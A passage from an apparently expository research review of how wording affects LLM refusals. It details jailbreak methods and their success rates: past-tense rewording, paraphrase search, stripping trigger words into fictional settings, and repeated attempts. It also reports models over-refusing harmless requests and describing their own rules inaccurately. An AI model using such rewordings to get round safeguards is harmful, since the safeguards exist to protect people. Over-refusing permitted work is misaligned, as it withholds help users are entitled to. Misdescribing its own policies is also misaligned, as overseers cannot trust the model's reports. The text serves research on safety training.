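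The rewording changed the tense and also turned commands into questions. The future-tense versions help separate the two changes because they were presumably questions too, though readers can't check this because the paper's appendix prints the past-tense instruction where the future-tense one should be. For GPT-4o, the future tense reached 61%, so much of the 88% does not depend on the past tense in particular, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it reached only 5%, and the past tense seems to account for most of the effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past tense may work better than the future tense because the training data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent. They think the main problem is that the refusal examples contained too few past-tense requests, which fits their finding that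 GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse such requests once they added some.

Rewording a request as a question about the past can also change what it asks for. A good answer to "How did people bake sourdough bread?" would still help someone who wants to bake some. But if a tenant wants a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, asking how tenants used to write such letters will get her advice instead of a letter. Past-tense questions likewise worked for nearly all requests about hacking and fraud, where the attacker wants information, but less often for harassment and disinformation, where the attacker often wants a finished text. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the lower rates to the more conspicuous words in those categories, which could also be right. They report separately that the method struggled with very specific requests, such as a poem praising a particular event.

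The two o1 models reasoned before they answered. Summaries of that reasoning show that they often identified the request as one that might be harmful, but answered anyway because the question was about history. Their answers were often less useful to an attacker, for example general information about writing an article instead of the article itself. OpenAI's separate filter in front of these models was also sensitive to the wording, and blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

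Training a model to resist another kind of attack gave little protection from past-tense questions. They succeeded more often with R2D2 than with any other model in the study, though R2D2 is a research model trained to resist an automated attack that appends strings of odd characters to a request. Such strings succeeded for 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with the newer GPT-4o, according to the Llama-3 judge. Past-tense questions succeeded for 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently fixed the weakness to odd strings by the time it released GPT-4o, but not the weakness to past-tense questions, which was not yet known.

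Andriushchenko and Flammarion published the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Its percentages describe models from 2024 and don't show how today's models respond to the past tense. Later studies extend the design. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares present, past and future versions of requests with versions that mix several periods. *Mood Matters* (2026) writes seven versions of each of the original 100 requests, and of 100 harmless requests that look harmful, varying the tense, the mood (command or question) and the voice (active or passive). This design is well suited to testing whether the past tense or the question form matters more, and whether a model that resists both has simply become more likely to refuse. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, found that the past tense also gets past the safeguards of recent image generators, and again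 works better than the future tense.

### Paraphrases and related questions

Andriushchenko and Flammarion searched for a wording that would defeat refusals. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model that refuses a harmful question also refuses ordinary-sounding questions that are close to it in meaning but weren't designed to defeat refusals. For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, they tested about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 questions on related matters.

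| Model | Original request succeeded | At least one paraphrase succeeded | Successful paraphrases per 1,000 | At least one related question succeeded | Successful related questions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 22 | 89% | 36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 53% | 15 | 91% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 68% | 25 | 89% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 92% | 264 | 99% | 123 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 88% | 182 | 96% | 71 |
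| Mistral 7B | 35% | 91% | 357 | 97% | 95 |

In the same experiment on GPT-4o, an attacker who can try a thousand related questions for each request will find one that works for 89 of the 100 requests. Someone who asks a single related question will get a harmful answer 3.6% of the time, or about once in 28 tries. The successes were unevenly spread. For 6 of the 100 requests, at least 100 related questions worked, so these six account for at least a quarter of all the successes. For a third of the requests, none of the thousand worked.

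The paraphrases are more like the rewordings of word limits than the related questions are, because they are supposed to keep the request the same. They worked better than the related questions against the bottom three models in the table, which often answered the original requests too, but worse against the top three. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers of the top three had used JailbreakBench's questions in safety training. If so, the models learned to refuse those questions and very similar ones, but still answered some that were less similar.

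The results for related questions less clearly show that models fail to recognise reworded requests. The judge rated each reply against the new question, not the original request. A success therefore means the model gave an unsafe answer to a question on the same subject, but it may not have supplied what was originally requested. Some of these successes might not count as jailbreaks under the definition in *SoK*, which has the judge compare the reply with the original request.

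In a stricter run with a few models, Addepalli and colleagues repeated each question four times and counted a success only if at least three replies were harmful. With GPT-4, paraphrases then succeeded for 41% of the requests and related questions for 82%. GPT-4 complied with a paraphrase for eight of the ten requests about malware and hacking but only one of the ten about disinformation. Each category has only ten requests, but past-tense questions, a quite different way of rewording, had shown the same pattern.

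### Triggering cues in the test sets

A model may refuse the requests in a public test set because their wording is easy to recognise. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests widely used to measure refusals and to build other tests, such as JailbreakBench. They found that the requests are full of triggering cues. Some cues, such as "steal", are negative in themselves. Others, such as "without getting caught", use ordinary words but suggest in context that the speaker has something to hide. They argue that real attackers rarely describe their plans so openly.

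They also found many near-duplicates among AdvBench's 520 requests. They turned each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. More than 45% of the requests had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another request, and more than 11% had a similarity of at least 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each mathematics problem tells its own small story, while AdvBench's requests are short commands that often begin alike. But the figures at 0.95 and 0.99 don't depend on it. A model that refuses a request and ten near-copies of it is credited with eleven refusals, although it has in effect refused only one request.

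Golchin and Wetter then reduced AdvBench to 207 distinct requests and had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests in both collections without the cues. They sent the original and rewritten versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1. To check whether the method worked on requests it was not designed around, they also tested it on a third collection, StrongREJECT, with Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

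| Test set | Requests | Original wording | First rewrite | After further rewrites of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% |

The percentages are average attack success rates over the ten models. The first rewrite is a single attempt, so repetition cannot explain the jump from 3.86% to 87.54%. The last column does include extra attempts. Even the lowest success rate for a first rewrite was 70.5%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench, where they had answered only 8.5% and 4% of the original requests, respectively.

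Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, so their employer stands to gain if developers conclude that the free public collections are inadequate. Anyone can check the duplicates because the test sets are public, but this commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the claim that removing the cues left the requests otherwise the same.

### Whether the rewritten requests keep their intent

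The rewriting replaced words that sound bad with neutral ones, and it moved real people, institutions and situations into an invented setting, such as the world of a game. The tenant's request, "Write an angry complaint to my landlord about the boiler", could become "Write a firm letter to my landlord about the boiler", which asks for nearly the same letter. It could also become a request for a villager's letter to the lord of the castle about a cold hearth. The reply might be a good complaint once the tenant changes the names, or it might be mostly about the castle and of little use to the tenant.

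Golchin and Wetter anticipated this problem. They had a language model write down each request's original harmful aim, and a judge then decided whether the reply served that aim and whether its details would work in the real world after reasonable adjustments. They counted a reply as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical, which is a better standard than counting every reply that isn't a refusal.

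GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the replies, so if it misunderstood a request when rewriting it, it might repeat the misunderstanding when judging the reply. Three human experts checked a sample of 100 replies, and the judge agreed with their majority on safety in 90% of cases and on practicality in 94%. Individual experts agreed with one another 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. Golchin and Wetter take this as a sign that the judge is at least as dependable as a person, but a majority of three is more consistent than any one of its members, so it is easier to agree with. The experts also rated only the replies and did not compare the rewritten requests with the originals, which would have directly tested whether the rewriting preserved the intent.

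On average, the judge rated between 98% and 100% of the unsafe replies practical. The experts disagreed about practicality in almost a quarter of their comparisons, so this uniformity suggests that the judge's standard for a reasonable adjustment was lenient.

Even if every rewritten request kept its intent, the experiment could not show that the cues caused the refusals. The invented setting may explain much of the higher success rate, because models often have good reason to treat fiction differently. Testing four versions of each request would separate the two changes: the original, the original with neutral words, the original wording in an invented setting, and both changes together. If neutral words alone raised the success rate from 4% to about 88%, the claim about cues would be right, but if they raised it only to 20%, most of the increase would be due to the invented setting.

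*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmful prompts that five Qwen3.5 models had refused and replaced the words that encourage refusal. Refusals fell by 19.5 percentage points in the model with 2 billion parameters and by 7.6 points in the largest, which has 27 billion. The share of replies that a safety classifier rated harmful rose by no more than 2.6 points in any of the five models. So in most cases where the new wording prevented a refusal, the model still did not give a harmful answer.

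On the contrast prompts from XSTest, which are harmful counterparts to harmless questions, the effect did not shrink with model size. The same kind of substitution lowered refusal rates by 16 to 18 points in the two smallest models and by 21 to 24 in the three larger ones. Both results are far below the 70 to 85 points in *Intent Laundering*. GPT-5.1 may have removed cues more thoroughly than word-by-word substitution can, and the ten models may depend on cues more than Qwen3.5 does. The invented setting is at least as likely to explain the gap.

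### Refusing harmless requests

If a model relies on certain cues to decide what to refuse, it will probably also refuse some harmless requests that contain them. Röttger and colleagues (2024) created XSTest to measure this, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A question about how to kill a frozen program counts as safe. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2025), is a larger collection of prompts that seem toxic but are not.

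Models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also sent some of the models they tested 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Llama-3 8B, which resisted past-tense rewording best, refused 19% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3%, but past-tense rewording got it to comply with 74% of the harmful requests. Llama-3 had a system prompt that encouraged refusals, so training alone does not explain the difference.

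In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) ran both over-refusal tests and SORRY-Bench on four models. SORRY-Bench has 450 prompts in 45 categories of harm, with 20 reworded versions of each prompt.

| Model | Refused, SORRY-Bench, original wording | Refused, SORRY-Bench, reworded | Refused, XSTest | Refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% | 41% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% | 38% | 87% |
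| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 19% | 36% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% | 76% | 100% |

The XSTest figures combine refusals of safe and unsafe prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal alone. A perfect model would refuse only the 200 unsafe prompts, which are 44% of the total. GPT-4.1's 41% could therefore mean that it made almost no mistakes, or that it refused many safe prompts and answered many unsafe ones. Only o4-mini's 76% is high enough to show over-refusal. Even if it refused all 200 unsafe prompts, it must also have refused at least 142 of the 250 safe ones, or about 57%.

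The OR-Bench figures need a similar correction. Mittal describes the set once as 1,319 harmless prompts and once as 1,974. The extra 655 may be OR-Bench's separate set of truly toxic prompts, which has about that many. If so, and if GPT-4.1 refused all 655, it refused about 22% of the harmless prompts, not 48%. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's rate would fall from 87% to about 81%, and o4-mini's would stay at 100%. Some of o4-mini's refusals may not have been its own, though, because Mittal ran the models through Microsoft's Azure service and counted prompts blocked by Azure's filter as refusals.

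Even with these corrections, o4-mini refused more of the reworded harmful prompts than any other model, but also more of the harmless ones. Its 75% refusal rate on reworded prompts is therefore weak evidence that it recognised harmful meaning better than the others did. DeepSeek made both errors, refusing most of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 14% of the reworded harmful ones in SORRY-Bench, as one would expect from a model that responds to how a request looks. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may balance the two errors better.

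### Rules that models state for themselves

The main purpose of Mittal's study was to have models put their trained constraints into words. She asked each model to describe its policy on each of the 45 categories, including whether it made exceptions and whether the phrasing of a request mattered. A language model then sorted the answers into four types. A rule was absolute if it required refusal every time, conditional if it allowed named exceptions, and adaptive if it also depended on phrasing. Answers too vague to test were classed as opaque.

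The four models described themselves very differently. DeepSeek claimed an absolute rule in 34 categories and Llama in 36, while GPT-4.1 gave adaptive rules in 32. All four gave the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories. Mittal then compared the stated rules with the models' behaviour:

consistency = (prompts on which the model did what its rule predicts) / (prompts for which the rule makes a prediction).

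Averaged over categories, the score was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek and 0.25 for Llama. The most common violation was answering a request in a category where the model's stated rule was to always refuse. The score mostly reflects how models respond to rewording, because the 9,000 reworded prompts far outnumber the 450 originals and all the recorded violations came from these two groups. When the stated rule is absolute, the score is close to a refusal rate. For example, o4-mini scored 0.78 on the categories where it had such a rule, and it refused 75% of reworded prompts overall.

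Some of the effect of rewording may come from how the replies were scored. The reworded prompts include dialect, misspellings and other languages. A program first searched each reply for 48 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counted a substantial reply without any of them as an answer. A refusal in Chinese would contain none of the English phrases, so unless the list also covered the other languages, the program counted some refusals as answers and the true drop for GPT-4.1 is smaller than 44 points.

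Several of the requests are also mild. DeepSeek claimed it would always refuse to promote a religion, then wrote a friendly post praising Hinduism when asked. Most people would find the post harmless and the claimed rule strange. The model described itself wrongly, and making it follow that description would only add to its over-refusals. Mittal acknowledges that the questions, which pressed for precise and testable commitments, may have led models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would.

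Two details of the method weaken the comparison between models. First, Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 to sort the rules because it was supposedly independent of the tested models, but it was one of them. GPT-4o later sorted the same rules and agreed in 87% of cases; most of the disagreements were about o4-mini. Second, o4-mini's high score excludes the 13 categories in which its answers were opaque. When asked about its hate speech policy, for example, it replied that it could not share it. This looks like over-refusal too, since a question about a safety policy is harmless, and perhaps it happened because the category's name was itself a triggering cue.

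### Plain requests to recent models

Golchin and Wetter say that developers' reports on the models they tested, including Google's on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4, found those models reasonably safe. From this, they infer that the developers' private tests probably depend on the same triggering cues as the public ones. That is possible, but the evidence is indirect. A developer could use quite different requests and still get a good result if it worded them plainly.

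An independent test found that recent models differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests, even without rewording. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) used no jailbreak and simply asked models to argue for harmful positions, for instance in favour of radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

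Yet the same Gemini model had answered only 1.93% of the original AdvBench requests and 0.35% of those in StrongREJECT. Google may have set looser limits on persuasive writing than on the subjects those collections emphasise, in which case the model was following its training. Or the model may have learned to refuse requests that resemble those in well-known test sets, and the persuasion requests were too different. Rewriting the persuasion requests in the style of AdvBench, with the same aims but more triggering cues, would help to show which explanation is right. If Gemini then refused them, its willingness to argue for extremism would depend on the wording, but if it still complied, Google's looser limits would be the more likely cause.

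## Whether wording sensitivity and jailbreaks are the same failure

A model that refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another seems to make the same mistake as a model that keeps a word limit only when the prompt states it in a familiar way. The argument for treating the two as one failure has four steps:

1. A refusal is compliance with a constraint that the model learned in training.
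2. Compliance with constraints depends partly on the wording of the prompt.
3. Refusal also depends partly on the wording of the prompt.
4. Therefore, someone who is free to choose the wording can find one that avoids refusal.

The first step is largely a matter of definition. The experiments with word limits and coding agents support the second, and studies that change very little in a request support the third. *Which Words a Model Fears* took harmless requests that models had wrongly refused and replaced one influential word with a neutral synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. *Mood Matters* changed only the grammar of harmful requests and counted a request as successful if any of ten replies was harmful. In all 16 models, conditional requests succeeded most often, with success rates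 15 to 71 points higher than those of direct commands.

The fourth step, however, needs only the third, because attackers could reword their way past refusals even if models kept every word limit. The argument therefore shows that both behaviours depend on wording, but not that they are the same failure. They would be the same failure in a useful sense if they had a common cause, so that fixing one would tend to fix the other.

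In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for treating wording sensitivity and jailbreaks as the same failure. They group jailbreaks with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For example, a model may answer an arithmetic question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user mentions liking it. They argue that in both cases the model behaves well on a clean prompt and goes wrong when irrelevant cues are added. On this view, developers can correct the inconsistency by training the model to respond to the second prompt as it does to the first, without writing out the right answer to either.

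*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* also calls both of these failures of invariance, but it counts it as a different type of failure when a model knows a relevant safety fact and doesn't mention it. Neither study tested rewordings of word limits, prohibitions or agents' rules, so their experiments don't directly support putting those in the same category.

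### Why refusals fail to generalise

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and researchers still use them. The first is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Suppose a developer trains a tutoring chatbot to give hints instead of answers, using only English examples. The chatbot might give a full answer to a question in Latin, because it learned Latin from its general training but never learned to withhold answers in Latin. The second is competing objectives, in which a prompt makes refusing conflict with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions. For example, a student might ask the chatbot a question in English and insist on a single number with no other text. The chatbot cannot follow that instruction and still give only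 a hint.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks around each explanation and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both since replaced. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts. One attack added rules that made a refusal hard to express. When the researchers reversed those rules, GPT-4 no longer answered any of the prompts, so the conflict between objectives mattered, not just the extra text. They classify replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as exploiting mismatched generalisation, and role-play as mostly exploiting competing objectives.

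Both explanations have parallels in how models handle written constraints. Models kept word limits best when the prompt contained the common phrase "exactly N words", as we would expect from mismatched generalisation if most training examples used that phrase. Rana's model suppressed forbidden words only in its last layers and failed most often when the word was the obvious answer, which looks more like competing objectives. If this is right, wording sensitivity and jailbreaks share at least two causes.

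Later research hasn't settled how much competing objectives and mismatched generalisation each contribute to jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines techniques that a model resists one at a time and presents the results as support for mismatched generalisation. But combining techniques can also intensify the conflict between objectives, so the results are weak evidence for one explanation over the other. Both papers class harmful requests presented as educational under competing objectives, but refusal training may have included few such requests, in which case they also fit mismatched generalisation.

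*Mood Matters* provides better evidence, because the researchers changed the training data. They first found that 59% to 87% of user prompts in the training data of three open models ended in a command rather than a question, depending on the model and the stage of training. They then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: one without examples of refusals, one with refusals of commands only, and one with refusals of requests in varied grammatical forms. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries, for six of the eight forms they tested.

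| Form of the request | No refusal examples | Refusals of commands only | Refusals of varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |

Refusals of commands carried over to statements but hardly at all to conditionals, and varied examples removed most of the difference, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But with the varied examples, harmful answers to commands rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers suggest this happened because this version was trained on fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of its training still rewarded obeying commands.

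However, narrow refusal training cannot be the whole cause. The gap between commands and conditionals was already 52 points in the version trained without refusal examples, and refusal training on commands widened it to 85 points. The original gap must come from the model's earlier training or from the rest of the instruction data, so a general sensitivity to wording could still be part of the cause.

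The results also help show whether the tense or the question form gets past refusals, which the original past-tense study left open. When training covered only commands, present-tense questions succeeded for 38% of requests and past-tense questions for 58%. Both seem to matter, and the question form has the larger effect.

### Refusals in the first few words

A small change of wording can change a whole reply because the first few words of the reply largely determine the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They took harmful answers and measured how much safety training had changed the model's predictions at each position k in the answer:

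D(k) = Σ P_trained(v) · log [P_trained(v) / P_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next, and P_trained and P_base are its probabilities with and without safety training. If D(k) is zero, training changed nothing at that position. In the Llama and Gemma models they tested, D(k) was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Two other experiments are consistent with this explanation. Models with no safety training mostly gave safe replies once the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal. For Llama-2-7B, harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In safety-trained models, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% when the reply already contained the start of a harmful answer.

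Suppose a rewording lowers the chance that a reply opens with a refusal from 95% to 60%. It has changed only the odds of the first few words, but the rest of the reply usually follows from them. Shallow alignment therefore explains how a modest effect of wording can have large consequences. It does not explain why the wording affects the opening words. It also has no obvious counterpart in word limits, where every word of the reply counts equally.

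Newer work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and found that the total suppression of unsafe tokens was about three times as large as with a standard method. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm grow stronger as a harmful reply continues, but show up clearly only when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of a reply. A model may therefore continue a harmful reply even when its internal state contains signs that the reply is harmful.

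### How models represent harm and refusal

A model might answer a reworded request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but the refusal does not follow. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to tell these apart in three small open-weight models. They recorded the model's internal numbers at the last token of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request. At each point they computed

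s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where h is the set of internal numbers for a new prompt, μ₁ is their average over harmful prompts that the model refused, μ₂ is the average over harmless prompts that it answered, and cos measures how closely two sets of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means that the new prompt is closer to the refused harmful ones.

The two positions gave opposite results for prompts that the model handled wrongly. Harmful prompts that it answered still scored like other harmful prompts at the end of the request, but like harmless ones at the end of the whole prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first position mainly encodes harmfulness and the second mainly encodes refusal.

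The researchers tested this by changing the model's internal numbers directly. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing the numbers in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

The researchers then used the harmfulness score to classify successful jailbreak prompts. The table shows how many of these prompts still scored as harmful.

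| Model | Odd strings added | Request placed in a prepared template | Request reworded persuasively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

In the two Llama models, jailbreaks that added text mostly left the representation of harm unchanged and weakened the refusal, while persuasive rewordings often changed the representation itself. In Qwen2, however, jailbreak templates changed the representation more often than the rewordings did. Persuasive rewordings also add arguments, so they aren't pure paraphrases. Still, the results are evidence against a single internal cause for all jailbreaks.

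Other studies support the distinction between harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions separate in certain layers across five families of models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that they are also partly distinct in longer conversations.

*Mood Matters* looked for the same distinction with its grammatical rewordings. A classifier trained to detect harm from the model's internal activations on commands was about as accurate on the other forms. The researchers conclude that models still recognise the harm and only fail to act on it. But the classifier was only about 70% accurate, when guessing would give 50%, so it cannot show that the model recognised the harm in the particular requests it answered.

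In a more informative experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small model, the researchers found an internal feature that responds to commands and artificially raised its activity. The model then refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another grammatical form. Raising randomly chosen features produced refusals in only 18% of cases. The researchers had selected the feature partly for its effect on refusal, which accounts for some of this success. Raising it also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it had answered. Lowering it on harmful commands prevented refusal in 23% of cases, but produced a harmful answer in only 8%. Refusal in this model thus seems to depend on both harm and grammar, but more on harm.

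*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found a similar effect with opinions. A model could refuse a harmful opinion written as a statement but accept the same opinion written as a question followed by "Yes". A harmless example of the two forms is "Cats should live indoors" and "Should cats live indoors? Yes". The model's internal numbers also differed between the two forms. When the researchers corrected this difference in 13 cases, refusal returned in 12. They had selected cases that showed the mismatch, so the result shows that the difference can cause a failure to refuse, but not how often it does.

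Some evidence also suggests that wording matters less for harmful requests than for harmless ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) removed trigger words from harmful prompts. Refusals did not fall in one model and fell from 66% to 59% in another. The first model also refused 59% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Alarming words may therefore cause many refusals of harmless requests, while removing them may prevent few refusals of harmful ones. This weakens the argument that rewording a request will avoid refusal because refusal depends on wording, at least for simple changes of vocabulary.

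*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone can't show which part of the process failed. If a rewording damages the model's representation of harm, the model needs more or better safety data. If the representation stays intact, developers should instead repair its link to refusal. The researchers tried to distinguish the two cases from internal measurements, but withdrew that attempt after it failed its checks.

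### Objections to a common cause

**Rewording a rule is different from rewording a request.** A model could be good at interpreting new wordings of a rule but bad at recognising that the rule covers a reworded request, like a new employee who understands every version of a privacy policy but doesn't notice that answering a friendly question would reveal private information.

A language model processes reworded constraints and jailbreak prompts as text in the same way, so a weakness in reading unfamiliar wording could affect its response to either. This argument is plausible, but it shows only that the two failures could have a common cause.

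**A new wording may be evidence of a different intent.** Someone who asks how people did something in the past may really be a historian. Let w be the wording of a request. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person wants to misuse the answer are

odds(misuse given w) = odds(misuse) × P(w given misuse) / P(w given no misuse).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the odds that a requester intends misuse are 1 to 20 before the model reads the wording. If people who intend misuse are ten times as likely as others to choose a blunt wording, the odds rise to 1 to 2. If they are half as likely to choose a historical wording, the odds fall to 1 to 40. A model could then reasonably refuse the blunt request and answer the historical one, even if both answers would contain the same facts.

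But attackers can choose their wording after learning what works. Once they all phrase their requests as questions about history, that phrasing no longer suggests innocence. For the most dangerous information, the content of the answer should also matter more than the asker's likely motive. The objection is therefore strongest for requests with legitimate uses and for rewordings that add context. It is weak when the rewording only turns a command into a conditional, because that change gives almost no evidence of motive.

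**Many jailbreaks are not paraphrases.** Irpan and colleagues use pairs in which the second prompt contains the first plus extra text, such as role-play. *On-Policy Consistency Training* describes its pairs the same way, although one of its printed examples rewrites the request completely. Neither kind of pair is comparable to two wordings of the same word limit.

Irpan and colleagues could answer that invariance covers more than paraphrases, and that a model should also ignore added text that makes no difference to what it ought to do. But role-play should change the reply to a request for a bedtime story, and a system prompt is added text meant to change the model's behaviour. We therefore need to know which requests the model should refuse before we can say which additions are irrelevant.

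The claim that wording sensitivity and jailbreaks are the same failure would be nearly empty if all requests that deserve refusal counted as "the same." Any harmful request that a model answers would then be a failure of invariance, because the model refused some other request that deserved refusal. The claim would mean only that the model made a mistake. It is more informative if it is limited to rewordings that people judge equivalent without consulting the safety policy, but it then excludes jailbreaks that use role-play or added instructions, which belong under competing objectives.

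**The internal causes may differ.** Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that jailbreaks work in more than one way, so they probably don't all share a cause with miscounted words. Irpan and colleagues' results also hint at different causes. Training a model to keep its internal numbers the same across a pair of prompts reduced sycophancy about as well as training it to give the same output. But it was much less effective against jailbreaks, which still succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% after output training. The comparison isn't clean, because the internal method compares only the text that the two prompts share at the end, and some jailbreaks add text there.

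Even if wording sensitivity and jailbreaks involve different internal mechanisms, both could come from training on too few wordings. Such training might produce a command detector that feeds into refusal and, separately, a habit of counting carefully only after the phrase "exactly N words". Developers could then reduce both failures with more varied examples, even though no single internal repair would fix both. Given these objections, the claim that the failures are the same is most plausible if it means they share an origin in training, but no experiment has yet confirmed this for both behaviours in one model.

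### How repeated attempts magnify small effects

Jailbreaks can look like a much more severe failure than wording sensitivity because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises quickly with k even when p is small.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
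|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |

These figures are calculated, not fitted to any model. If a rewording raises the success rate of a single attempt from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rises by about 70 points. Two models that differ slightly in sensitivity to wording can therefore have very different attack success rates after repeated attempts.

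Attempts are usually not independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. If 10% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average chance per attempt is 10%, but 20 attempts per request succeed for only 10% of requests. When p varies between requests, using the average p in the formula gives an upper limit on the share of requests that succeed at least once. In Addepalli and colleagues' study, 2.2% of paraphrases succeeded against GPT-4o. If the thousand or so paraphrases of each request had been independent, practically every request would have had at least one success, but only 67% did.

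*Mood Matters* shows the same thing on a smaller scale with Gemma-2 2B. With one reply per request and no randomness, the most effective grammatical form succeeded 24 percentage points more often than commands. With ten random replies, the difference was 60 points. If each attempt had a 24% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 60-point difference, since commands may also have succeeded sometimes over ten tries, but repetition clearly made the effect much larger.

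Shallow alignment helps explain why repeating a prompt works even without rewording it. Qi and colleagues point out that if a refusal depends on the first few words of the response, a random sample that starts differently can lead to a full answer.

By contrast, repeated attempts help someone who wants a constraint kept and can check the result. Under the "avoid" wording, models met the word limit in 28.9% of replies. If attempts were independent, ten replies would include at least one that met the limit about 97% of the time, and a program could pick it out. Dependence on wording is therefore a more serious weakness for a developer who needs every reply to be safe than for a user who can count words and try again.

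### A direct test across models

If the two failures have a common cause, models with large wording gaps on harmless constraints should also be easier to jailbreak by rewording. None of the studies cited so far measured both on the same set of models and correlated them.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closest. They tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts and asked when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 such prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and drew a link from the prompt to each of these. The similarity of two models is then

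number of links in both models / number of links in either model.

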